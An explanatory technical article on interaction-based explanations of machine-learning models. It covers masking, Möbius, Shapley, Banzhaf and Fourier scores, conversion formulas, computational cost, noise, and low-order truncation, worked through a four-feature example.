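# Interaction explanations for large inputs: low-order truncation, feature grouping and conversion between indices

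## What an interaction explanation costs

An interaction explanation describes how input features jointly change the output of a machine-learning model. The features may be words in a sentence, patches of an image or columns of a table. Simpler methods, known as feature attribution, give each feature one score for its share in the output. That is enough when features act independently, but often they do not. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, give the example of latitude and longitude. Each column carries some information, but only the two together give an exact location, and two separate scores cannot represent this joint effect.

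Interactions are hard to find because an input with n features has 2^n subsets of features to consider. A method that treats the model as a black box has to run it on a subset to learn what it does with that subset, and each run of a large language model takes time and money. For inputs with much more than twenty features, an interaction explanation therefore has to leave something out.

### Masking and the value function

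In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the movie review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to score sentiment. The full sentence scored +0.98, which is strongly positive. Masking a word hides it from the model, usually by replacing it with a neutral placeholder. With "never" masked, the score fell to −0.96.

Each word in this example is a player, a unit that is kept or masked as a whole. Sentences, image patches and groups of features can also be players. A coalition is the set of players left unmasked, and an evaluation is one run of the model on one masked version of the input. The budget is the number of evaluations allowed. Six words have 2^6 = 64 coalitions, ranging from the full sentence to the one with every word masked.

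The value function v(S) is the model's output, as one number, when only the players in coalition S remain. So v is 0.98 for all six words and −0.96 for the five without "never". For a classifier, the number is commonly a logit, the raw score of a class before the model converts it to a probability. Generated text has no such score, so *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the original answer becomes when part of the prompt is missing. *ProxySPEX* also uses S for the words that remain, as here, but *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the masked words in its version of the same sentence, so readers comparing the two papers have to swap the sets.

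Most models need a value for every feature, so masking a feature means choosing what to replace it with. One option is a fixed baseline. The first baseline proposed for images was an all-black picture, according to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). Another option, common for tables, is to average the model's output over values that the hidden columns might have taken.

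The choice of value function v can matter more than any later step. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) compares two value functions on the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated features. The first averages the output over the values the hidden feature tends to take given the visible one, so the correlation affects the scores. The second corrects for this dependence. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formulas give feature 1 a score of 0.75 with the plain average and 2 with the correction. The model and the rule for dividing credit are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from v, and changing the rule can't fix a badly chosen v.

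### The Möbius coefficient

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that v is 0 with every word masked, −0.5 with only "never" left, −0.6 with only "fails" left, and +0.4 with both left. The two separate effects add up to −1.1. The actual value is 1.5 higher, and this difference is the interaction between the two words. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, where "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect and their combination had a strongly positive one.

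The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the general form of that 1.5. It is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and Il Idrissi and colleagues build it up from below. The coefficient of the empty set is v(∅), the output with everything masked. The coefficient of a single player is what that player adds to v(∅). The coefficient of a pair is whatever remains of the pair's value after subtracting v(∅) and both single coefficients, and so on upwards. Two formulas connect v and m:

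$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The formula on the left rebuilds the model's output on any coalition by adding up the coefficients inside it. The formula on the right recovers the coefficients from the outputs. For a pair it has four terms:

$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The order of an interaction is the number of players in it, so a pair has order 2. Computing a coefficient of order k takes 2^k evaluations, so the coefficient of the complete input, which has n players, takes all 2^n.

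The formulas also show why masking one word at a time gives so little information. Masking "never" removes the 32 of 64 coefficients whose sets contain that word. The BERT score falls by 1.94, which is the sum of those 32 coefficients, and the two evaluations used to measure the fall are not enough to separate them.

### A four-feature example

In a small invented game with four features, only three coefficients are nonzero: m({1}) = 4, m({1,2}) = −2 and m({1,2,3,4}) = 12. The value of a coalition is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. Feature 1 therefore adds 4 on its own, feature 2 subtracts 2 when feature 1 is also present, and the 12 is added only when all four features are present.

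| Coalition S | Coefficients inside S | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 |
| {1} | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2} | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| {1,3,4} | 4 | 4 |
| {2,3,4} | none | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 4 − 2 + 12 | 14 |

Computing every coefficient up to order 2 takes eleven of the sixteen possible evaluations (the empty coalition, four single features and six pairs). Those coefficients add up to only 2, while the full output is 14, because most of the output comes from an interaction that appears only when all four features are present.

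### The Shapley value

Few people want to read sixteen coefficients, let alone a million. The most common summary is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In terms of Möbius coefficients the rule is short. Each m(T) goes in equal parts to the members of T:

$$\mathrm{SV}(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

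In the four-feature example, feature 1 gets all of the 4, half of the −2 and a quarter of the 12, which makes 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. Feature 2 gets −1 + 3 = 2, and features 3 and 4 get 3 each. These values sum to 14, the output on the full input. In general, Shapley values sum to v(all) − v(∅), a property called efficiency.

An older description of the Shapley value gives the same numbers. We start with every player masked, unmask them one at a time in some order, and credit each with the resulting change in v. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Feature 3 changes v only when the other three are already unmasked, and then it adds 12. It comes last in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 12/4 = 3.

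Equal division is a convention, and other ways of dividing the coefficients also add up to the full output. The usual defence of Shapley's rule is that it alone satisfies a certain list of axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues think this defence is weak for explaining models, since the axioms cover how to aggregate the coalition values but not whether v measured anything useful. They think efficiency is the property to insist on.

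The larger problem is that Shapley values don't show how features interact. A second game in which the four features simply add 6, 2, 3 and 3, with no interactions, has the same Shapley values as the example. Yet with feature 1 masked, the second game still gives 8 and the example gives 0. The same problem occurs with the made-up numbers for "never" and "fails". Each word receives half of the 1.5 interaction, so "never" ends at +0.25 and "fails" at +0.15, and both look mildly positive. *SPEX* reports that methods that score single words also attribute positive sentiment to both words in the real sentence.

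Interaction scores keep information that single-player scores leave out. An explanation of order 1 has one score per player, and an explanation of order n can list every Möbius coefficient. Muschalik and colleagues treat the choice of order as a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. Several competing scores exist for intermediate orders, including the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, which average a set's joint effect over the contexts in which it can appear.

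### Evaluations, coefficients and fitting

A claim that a method "scales" to a given number of features can refer to the number of evaluations (runs of the model), the number of coefficients to estimate and store, or the computation needed to get the coefficients from the evaluations, which does not involve the model. All three grow with the size of the input, but at different rates.

| Features | Coalitions | Pairs | Triples |
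|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

**Evaluations.** Computing exact scores for an arbitrary model requires evaluating every coalition. At one second per run, this would take about twelve days for 20 features and more than a year for 25. Running many copies of the model in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, evaluate games exhaustively only up to 25 players, or 33,554,432 coalitions per game. Practical budgets are far smaller. Butler and colleagues call 20,000 evaluations for a single input of 100 features prohibitively expensive for large models. The compute needed for one evaluation also depends on what the players are. Butler, Kang and colleagues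 (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, apply the same scheme to training examples, where leaving some out requires retraining the model.

The **number of coefficients** depends on the order of the explanation and is unaffected by the model's speed. At 1,000 features, storing one number for every triple takes about 1.3 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A computer can easily handle that, but a person could not read the list. Kang and colleagues note that for a prompt of 8,000 words, even if someone could run the model 2^8000 times, the resulting coefficients would hardly be interpretable.

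**Fitting.** In the regression approach that *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes, every new evaluation updates all the interaction estimates. But the regression must always estimate every interaction up to the chosen order, which means solving a matrix problem that grows with the number of interactions. According to Thies and colleagues, ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a regression, takes on the order of m·n^(2k) operations for m evaluations, n features and interactions up to order k. Doubling the number of features with the same number of evaluations therefore multiplies the work by about 16 for pairs (k = 2) and about 64 for triples (k = 3).

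Depending on the case, the bottleneck can be running the model or computing the explanation from its outputs. For 20 features and a complete set of evaluations, converting outputs to Möbius coefficients takes on the order of n·2^n steps, or about 21 million. An ordinary laptop can do that quickly, so nearly all the time goes to running the model. For 1,000 features and a pairwise explanation, computing the explanation can become the bottleneck. There are 500,501 unknowns, including the constant and the single features. The square matrix that a textbook least-squares fit builds from them has about 250 billion entries, or two terabytes at eight bytes each, no matter how fast the model runs. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues held the number of masks fixed and still found that running time grew very rapidly with input length for indices that enumerate all interactions.

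A least-squares fit without further assumptions has a unique answer only if there are at least as many distinct evaluations as unknowns. Fitting all pairs therefore requires at least 5,051 evaluations for 100 features and 500,501 for 1,000. With fewer, many different sets of coefficients fit the observed outputs equally well, and the data alone cannot determine which set is right. A method that uses fewer evaluations must assume something about the model, for instance that most coefficients are close to zero. Whether such an assumption holds depends on the model and the input, not on the speed of the algorithm.

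There are three main ways to keep the number of interactions manageable. The first is to limit the order, keeping only interactions among a few features, such as pairs, and either dropping higher-order ones or including their effects in the remaining scores. The second is to merge features. For example, grouping 1,000 words into 20 passages leaves only 190 pairs, but the explanation can no longer separate the effects of words within a passage. The third is to search for a few strong interactions of any order without listing all the candidates. This relies on the observation by Butler and colleagues that only a small number of interactions have much influence on the output.

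## Converting between Möbius, Shapley, Banzhaf and Fourier scores

A value function on n players consists of 2^n numbers, one per coalition. The Möbius coefficients, Shapley interactions, Banzhaf interactions and Fourier coefficients are four other lists of 2^n numbers that contain the same information. Different methods compute different lists, so comparing their results requires the formulas that connect them. Correctly computed scores for the same features can differ, even in sign. In the four-feature example, features 1 and 2 have a Möbius coefficient of −2, a Shapley interaction of +2 and a Banzhaf interaction of +1.

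### The joint effect in one context

Whether two words reinforce or weaken each other can depend on which other words are visible. The discrete derivative measures the joint effect of a set of players S in one such context, meaning a coalition T that contains no member of S. For a pair it is

$$\Delta_{\{i,j\}}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is the effect of unmasking j when i is visible, minus the effect of unmasking j when i is masked. *Faith-Shap* (2022) reads a positive derivative as a positive interaction in the presence of T, and a negative one as a negative interaction. For a set of any size, the derivative is an alternating sum over the subsets of S:

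$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T\cup L).$$

With T empty, this is the formula for the Möbius coefficient m(S). In other contexts the derivative also picks up interactions that join S to members of T. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, give the general relation:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq T} m(S\cup L).$$

In the four-feature example, where m({1}) = 4, m({1,2}) = −2 and m({1,2,3,4}) = 12, the pair {1,2} has four possible contexts.

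| Context T | Both, only 1, only 2, neither | Joint effect of {1,2} |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 2 − 4 − 0 + 0 | −2 |
| {3} | 2 − 4 − 0 + 0 | −2 |
| {4} | 2 − 4 − 0 + 0 | −2 |
| {3,4} | 14 − 4 − 0 + 0 | 10 |

Features 1 and 2 weaken each other until both 3 and 4 are visible. At that point the four-way interaction adds its 12.

### Two ways to average over contexts

An interaction index turns these joint effects into one number by averaging them. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, which amounts to flipping a fair coin for each of the other players. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight and splits it equally among the contexts of that size. With s = |S| and t = |T|, the formulas are

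$$I_{\mathrm{B}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T), \qquad I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \frac{1}{n-s+1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-s}{t}^{-1}\Delta_S v(T).$$

For the pair {1,2}, the Banzhaf index is (−2 − 2 − 2 + 10)/4 = 1. The Shapley index averages one value per context size: −2 for size zero, −2 for size one and 10 for size two, which gives 6/3 = 2.

According to Grabisch and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda first proposed an interaction index for pairs of players. Grabisch extended it to sets of any size, and Roubens built a parallel index from the Banzhaf value, which measures a player's power in a game. For a single player, Grabisch's index reduces to the Shapley value and Roubens's to the Banzhaf value.

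Anyone who already has the Möbius coefficients can skip the averaging:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}, \qquad I_{\mathrm{B}}(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

An interaction T contributes to the joint effect of S only in contexts that contain all k members of T outside S, and the denominators come from the probability of such a context. For the Banzhaf index, each member is visible independently with probability 1/2, so all k are visible with probability 1/2^k. For the Shapley index, suppose we unmask the players in random order, with S moving as one block. The block comes after all k other members with probability 1/(k+1). In the example, k is 2 for the four-way interaction, so the pair receives −2 + 12/3 = 2 under Shapley and −2 + 12/4 = 1 under Banzhaf.

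The gap widens quickly with order. A pair inside a ten-player interaction receives 1/9 of its coefficient in the Shapley index and 1/256 in the Banzhaf index. Large interactions therefore contribute noticeably to pairwise Shapley scores but almost nothing to pairwise Banzhaf scores. Banzhaf values also lack the efficiency property of Shapley values. In the example, they are 4.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which sum to 8, but the full output is 14.

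The Shapley and Banzhaf indices belong to a larger family of indices that average discrete derivatives using weights that depend only on the sizes of S, T and N. Thies and colleagues work with this whole family. They rely on a 2006 result by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal that each index in it is a weighted sum of the Möbius coefficients of S and its supersets. Only the weights differ between indices, so all of them can be computed from the same Möbius coefficients.

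### Why one pair can have three scores

Suppose each of the other players stays visible with probability x, independently of the rest. The expected joint effect of S is then a polynomial in x:

$$D_S(x) = \sum_{T\supseteq S} m(T)\, x^{|T|-|S|}.$$

For features 1 and 2, the function is −2 + 12x², because features 3 and 4 are both visible with probability x². Grabisch and colleagues obtain each score from this function.

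| Score | Which other players are visible | Value for {1,2} |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | none (x = 0) | −2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | each with probability 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | each with probability x, averaged over x from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Co-Möbius coefficient | all (x = 1) | 10 |

The expected effect changes sign at x ≈ 0.41, so whether features 1 and 2 work together or against each other depends on the context. A person who wants to know what two words do on their own needs the Möbius coefficient. Someone who plans to delete two words from an otherwise intact prompt needs the co-Möbius coefficient, which takes only four evaluations for a pair. For people with no particular context in mind, the Shapley and Banzhaf indices are compromises that weight the contexts differently.

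The difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley averages matters more for long inputs. With 100 players, each pair leaves 98 others, and more than 95% of the contexts in the Banzhaf average keep between 39 and 59 of them. The Banzhaf index therefore reflects almost entirely inputs that are about half masked. The Shapley average gives each context size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly complete contexts count as much as half-full ones.

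*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) considers a version of the Banzhaf index in which each player has its own probability of being present. Averaging over all possible choices of those probabilities gives the ordinary Banzhaf index. If all players instead share a single probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Shapley index. A shared probability makes players tend to be present or absent together, which is why the Shapley index puts extra weight on nearly empty and nearly complete contexts.

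The polynomial can also be used to compute scores, because its degree is at most n − |S| and so its values at n − |S| + 1 points determine it. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) applies this to a surrogate, a simpler function fitted to the model. The surrogate is a tensor network, which stores a huge table of coefficients as a product of small tables. The method scales all the players outside S by a common factor, evaluates the surrogate at enough values of that factor to determine the polynomial, and computes the Shapley interaction from it. For k players this takes 2^k(n − k + 1) calls to the surrogate, or 396 for a pair among 100 players. The method needs a function that accepts fractional inputs, so it does not work directly on a model whose words can only be masked or visible.

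### Recovering the Möbius coefficients

The conversion from Möbius coefficients to Banzhaf interactions has a simple inverse, with alternating signs:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\left(-\tfrac12\right)^{|T|-|S|} I_{\mathrm{B}}(T).$$

The inverse for the Shapley index needs the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas for sums of powers:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S} B(|T|-|S|)\; I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(T).$$

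The sequence starts with B(0) = 1, B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0 and B(4) = −1/30. These numbers cancel the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the forward formula.

A two-player AND makes a convenient test. Let v be 1 when both players are visible and 0 otherwise. The two-player formulas that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write out give m({1,2}) = 1 and zero for the other three coefficients. The forward formula then gives Shapley interactions of 1 for the pair, 1/2 for each player and 1/3 for the empty set. Going back:

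$$m(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$
$$m(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 0,$$
$$m(\emptyset) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac16\cdot 1 = 0.$$

Some textbooks and software libraries set B(1) to +1/2. With that convention the formula would return m({1}) = 1, wrongly giving player 1 an effect on its own, so it is worth testing an implementation on the AND example before trusting it.

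The last line of the test uses the score of the empty set, which explanations rarely list because it describes no feature. The inversion still recovers every other coefficient without it, and evaluating the model once with all features masked gives m(∅) = v(∅).

The same inversion works in the four-feature example, where the Shapley interaction is 2 for the pair {1,2}, 6 for each of the triples {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, and 12 for the full set. It gives 2 − ½(6 + 6) + ⅙ · 12 = −2, which is the correct Möbius score for {1,2}.

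### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier transform describes v with a different set of building blocks. For each set S there is a parity function, which equals +1 on coalitions that contain an even number of S's members and −1 on coalitions that contain an odd number. The Fourier coefficient F(S) is the weight of that function in v:

$$v(T) = \sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(S), \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(T).$$

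F(∅) is the average output over all coalitions. For any nonempty S, F(S) compares the outputs of coalitions that contain an even number of members of S with the outputs of those that contain an odd number.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the links to Möbius and Banzhaf scores:

$$F(S) = (-1)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|}}, \qquad m(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T), \qquad I_{\mathrm{B}}(S) = (-2)^{|S|}F(S).$$

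The Banzhaf interaction of a set is thus its Fourier coefficient multiplied by a constant that depends only on the size of the set. The Shapley interaction needs more terms. Kang and colleagues show in the appendix to *SPEX* that supersets contribute only if they differ from S by an even number of players:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{\substack{T\supseteq S\\ |T|-|S|\ \text{even}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

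For the pair {1,2} this is 4 · (0.25 + 0.75/3) = 2, since F({1,2}) = 0.25 and F({1,2,3,4}) = 0.75. The full conversion of the example looks like this:

| Set S | Möbius | Shapley | Banzhaf | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 3.73 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| {1} | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | −2.25 |
| {2} | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| {3}, {4} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| {1,2} | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| every other pair | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
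| every triple | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.75 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.75 |

The conversion table in *ProxySPEX*, by Butler and colleagues, misprints the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(T) for sets of every size, which is correct only for single players. Kang and colleagues give (−2)^|T| · F(T), which agrees with Grabisch and Labreuche and with the definition. For the pair {1,2}, the misprinted formula gives −0.5, but the average over the four contexts is +1. For a triple, it gives 1.5 instead of 6. The error grows with order, so a ranking based on this formula would rank high-order interactions too low. The first line of the *SPEX* derivation of the Shapley formula also has m(S) where it should have m(T), but this is harmless because the later lines are correct.

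In these formulas, a coalition is the set of visible players. If a program records the masked players instead, every Fourier coefficient of odd order changes sign, so correct formulas can still give wrong scores.

Fourier coefficients are useful despite their awkward signs because, over uniformly random masks, the variance of v equals the sum of F(S)² over all non-empty sets S. In the example this sum is about 11.94, of which feature 1 alone accounts for 5.06, or 42%. Grabisch and Labreuche connect this to Sobol' indices, a standard statistical tool for dividing an output's variance among its inputs. They extend v to inputs that vary continuously between 0 and 1, where S's share of the variance is F(S)²/3^|S|. Squared scores can't distinguish reinforcement from cancellation, so they complement the signed indices but don't replace them.

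### When conversion is free

A complete list of all 2^n scores of one kind determines the scores of every other kind, so we can convert between them without losing information or running the model again. Grabisch explains this with linear algebra in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, where every choice of building blocks for v comes with an invertible transform that computes their weights.

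A program can quickly convert Möbius coefficients to Banzhaf interactions by taking the players one at a time. For each player i and each set S without i, it adds half of the current entry for S ∪ {i} to the entry for S. On the two-player AND, the only nonzero entry at the start is 1 for the pair. The step for player 1 puts 1/2 in the entry for {2}. The step for player 2 then puts 1/2 in the entry for {1} and 1/4 in the entry for the empty set, which completes the conversion. For 20 players, the conversion takes about 10.5 million additions.

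Shapley weights do not factor like this, because 1, 1/2, 1/3 are not successive powers of one number. Summing the formula directly means going through all 3^n pairs of nested sets, about 3.5 billion for 20 players, which is slower but still requires no model evaluations.

Converting a short list of nonzero coefficients also takes little computation, even when the input is long. In the formulas that start from Möbius or Fourier coefficients, the coefficient for T affects only the scores of T and its subsets. A surrogate with 200 coefficients of order at most 5 therefore requires at most 200 × 32 = 6,400 additions, whether the input has 50 features or 1,000. Sets that receive no additions have a score of zero. Butler and colleagues use this to compute Shapley, Banzhaf and other scores from one sparse surrogate, and Thies and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for surrogates that are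 sums of Möbius terms.

The saving depends on the order of the entries. A coefficient of order 30 has over a billion subsets, but only 435 of them are pairs, so it helps to compute only the orders one intends to report. Conversion can also turn a short list of coefficients into a long one. The four-feature example has three nonzero Möbius coefficients but sixteen nonzero Fourier coefficients. In the other direction, a parity function on five players has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient but 32 Möbius coefficients, the largest of them 32 times the size of the Fourier coefficient.

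Scores obtained this way describe the surrogate. Thies and colleagues point out about *ProxySPEX* that exact Fourier coefficients of a fitted function give that function's exact interactions, which may differ from the model's. Conversion does not change the fitting error.

### When conversion fails

Most explanations stop at a low order, and then the inversion formulas lack some of their inputs. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) contains a formula for rebuilding v from Shapley interactions of order 1 and 2. For a game with v(∅) = 0, it is

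$$\hat v_2(T) = \sum_{i\in T} I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(\{i\}) \;-\; \frac12\sum_{\{i,j\}\text{ split by }T} I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(\{i,j\}),$$

where T splits a pair if it contains exactly one of the two players. The −1/2 is the Bernoulli number B(1). If one continues the construction up to order n, it reproduces every game exactly. Stopping at order 2 gives this for the four-feature example:

| Coalition | v | Rebuilt from orders 1 and 2 |
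|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 0 |
| {2,3,4} | 0 | 3 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 14 | 14 |

The rebuilt values themselves define a valid game. Its single coefficients are 1, −3, −3 and −3, its pair coefficients are 2 for {1,2} and 4 for every other pair, and all its coefficients above order 2 are zero. This game and the original have identical Shapley values and identical pairwise Shapley interactions, so no formula can determine from those ten numbers which game they came from.

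A four-player game with v(∅) = 0 has 15 free values, so its four Shapley values leave an 11-dimensional family of games with the same Shapley values. Grabisch treats describing this family as the inverse problem for the Shapley value. Adding the six pairwise scores reduces the family to five dimensions, one for each of the four triples and one for the full set.

Converting between two low-order lists fails for the same reason. The Banzhaf interaction of {1,2} is 1 in the original game and 2 in the rebuilt one, so pairwise Shapley scores do not determine pairwise Banzhaf scores. The Möbius coefficients up to order 2 do not determine either index, because they leave out the coefficient of 12. Banzhaf and Fourier scores are the exception because they convert set by set. Pairwise Fourier coefficients therefore determine pairwise Banzhaf interactions, whatever the higher-order terms are.

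Low-order scores are enough for conversion if the game is k-additive, meaning that all its Möbius coefficients above order k are zero, because the missing inputs to the inversion are then zeros. At order k, the Möbius, Shapley and Banzhaf scores coincide, since no larger interaction can contribute. Grabisch and Labreuche give the case k = 2, where the Shapley interaction of a pair is its Möbius coefficient, and the Shapley value of a player is its own coefficient plus half the sum of the coefficients of the pairs that include it. Low-order scores alone can't show that a game is k-additive, so one has to assume it or test it on further evaluations. Indices with a built-in maximum order, such as Shapley-Taylor, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, apply to any game and handle interactions above that order in different ways.

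### Noise and high orders

The formulas are exact, but the evaluations of v may be noisy, for instance when v averages over a random sample of replacement values for the masked features. A Möbius coefficient of order s adds and subtracts 2^s evaluations, so if each carries independent noise of variance σ², the coefficient has noise of variance 2^s · σ². At order 10 the noise's standard deviation is 32 times that of a single evaluation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 in the output becomes 3.2 in the coefficient.

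Noise in an estimated Fourier coefficient does not grow with order, because each coefficient is an average over all the evaluations. An estimate from M random coalitions has noise of variance σ²/M, whatever the size of S. Sampling also causes error because the other coefficients do not cancel exactly on a sample, but that error does not grow with order either.

The underlying difference between Möbius and Fourier scores is how much their building blocks overlap. The block for a Möbius coefficient m(S) is 1 on coalitions that contain all of S and 0 elsewhere. With four players, the blocks for {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4} agree on 15 of the 16 coalitions, so only the model's output on the remaining coalition can separate them. Any two of the parity functions used in the Fourier transform agree on exactly half of the coalitions, which makes them easy to tell apart. They are orthonormal, unlike the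 Möbius blocks. Kang and colleagues moved to the Fourier transform for this reason. They report that the earlier algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, which searched for a few large Möbius coefficients, fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise.

Converting a complete list of noisy Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients gives the same variance, 2^s · σ², as computing the Möbius coefficients directly. Setting most Fourier coefficients to zero before converting can reduce this variance. For example, if a surrogate is estimated from 10,000 random evaluations and keeps ten Fourier coefficients that contain a given triple, the noise in the triple's Möbius coefficient has a variance of roughly 0.06σ², compared with 8σ² for the direct calculation. This only helps if the discarded coefficients were close to zero, since dropping a large one replaces noise with bias. The factor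 (−2)^|S| in the formula also still multiplies any remaining error. With the same 10,000 evaluations, a single kept coefficient at order 10 gives a variance of about 105σ².

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because averaging over contexts may not cancel them. Heidari and colleagues show that if a surrogate is off by at most ε on every coalition, the resulting error is at most 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pairwise Shapley interaction and 2^k · ε for an interaction of order k. A surrogate that predicts every output to within 0.05 could still be off by up to 0.2 for a pair and 1.6 for a set of five.

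Even when the model is deterministic, the estimates have sampling error if the budget covers only some of the coalitions. Thies and colleagues analyse an estimator that reuses each sampled evaluation for every interaction score. When it samples all coalition sizes equally often, their bound on the variance of an order-k Shapley interaction estimate (k ≥ 2) grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of evaluations, where n is the number of players. With 100 players, triples therefore need about 100 times as many evaluations as pairs to keep the same bound.

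## Four ways to define an explanation cut off at low order

An explanation of order 2 has scores for single features and pairs, but the model may also contain interactions among three or more features. These can be left out or added to the remaining scores in more than one way. In the four-feature example, where m({1}) = 4, m({1,2}) = −2 and m({1,2,3,4}) = 12, a definition has to specify whether and how the 12 is added to the scores for single features and pairs. The literature has four main definitions, the last of which has two versions.

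| Definition, at order 2 | Pair {1,2} | Every other pair | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3, 4 (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rest | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| n-Shapley | 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 14 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 14 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 10.25 |

The total is what the explanation adds up to on the full input, where the model's output is 14. For Faith-Banzhaf, it includes a constant of 2.25. The score for the pair {1,2} is negative, zero or positive depending on the definition. The pair {3,4} has a Möbius coefficient of zero, but its score is positive in the last four of the five rows. Features 3 and 4 never lower the output, but they have negative scores in three rows.

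### Sharing out the large interactions

To compare these definitions, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat v as a sum of pure interactions, one for each Möbius coefficient. The pure interaction of a set T contributes m(T) when all of T is visible and nothing otherwise. The methods are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. A method is therefore fully described by how it divides a single pure interaction.

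Let k be the highest order that the explanation permits. All the definitions in the table leave a pure interaction where it is if it has at most k members, and differ only in how they treat larger ones. For a non-empty set S of at most k players, they all have the form

$$\text{score}(S) = m(S) + \sum_{T\supset S,\ |T|>k} w(|S|,|T|)\; m(T),$$

where w(s,t) is the share of a t-way interaction that goes to each of its subsets of size s.

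The usual axioms then constrain the shares. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to every set containing a feature that never affects the output, so a pure interaction can only go to subsets of its own members. Symmetry requires equal shares for subsets of the same size. Efficiency requires the shares of each interaction to add up to 1, so that the scores sum to v(all) − v(∅).

At order 1, only the Shapley value meets these conditions, and it gives each member 1/t. At order 2, infinitely many rules meet them. For a three-way interaction, one rule could give 1/3 to each pair and nothing to the single features, while another could give 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each feature, and both add up to 1. *Faith-Shap* starts from this lack of a unique rule, and each definition that keeps the total adds a different requirement to single one out.

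Other methods redistribute even small interactions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn analyse one that applies the Shapley value twice and so gives half of a pure pair interaction to the pair and a quarter to each member. In the example, feature 2 would get −0.5 from its interaction with feature 1, although it has no effect by itself. They propose an axiom that rules this out and a corrected method that satisfies it.

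The definitions agree at full order, when k equals the number of players, because there are no higher-order interactions left to distribute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, at this order, the Möbius coefficients are the only interaction values that satisfy efficiency, the dummy condition, their new axiom and a weak form of linearity.

They also object to treating all members of an interaction alike. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value credits each feature with half the output. Integrated gradients, which uses the model's derivatives, gives 100/101 of the output to feature 1, which they find more equitable. A method that only masks features cannot make this distinction, because it never evaluates the model at feature values between the baseline and the input.

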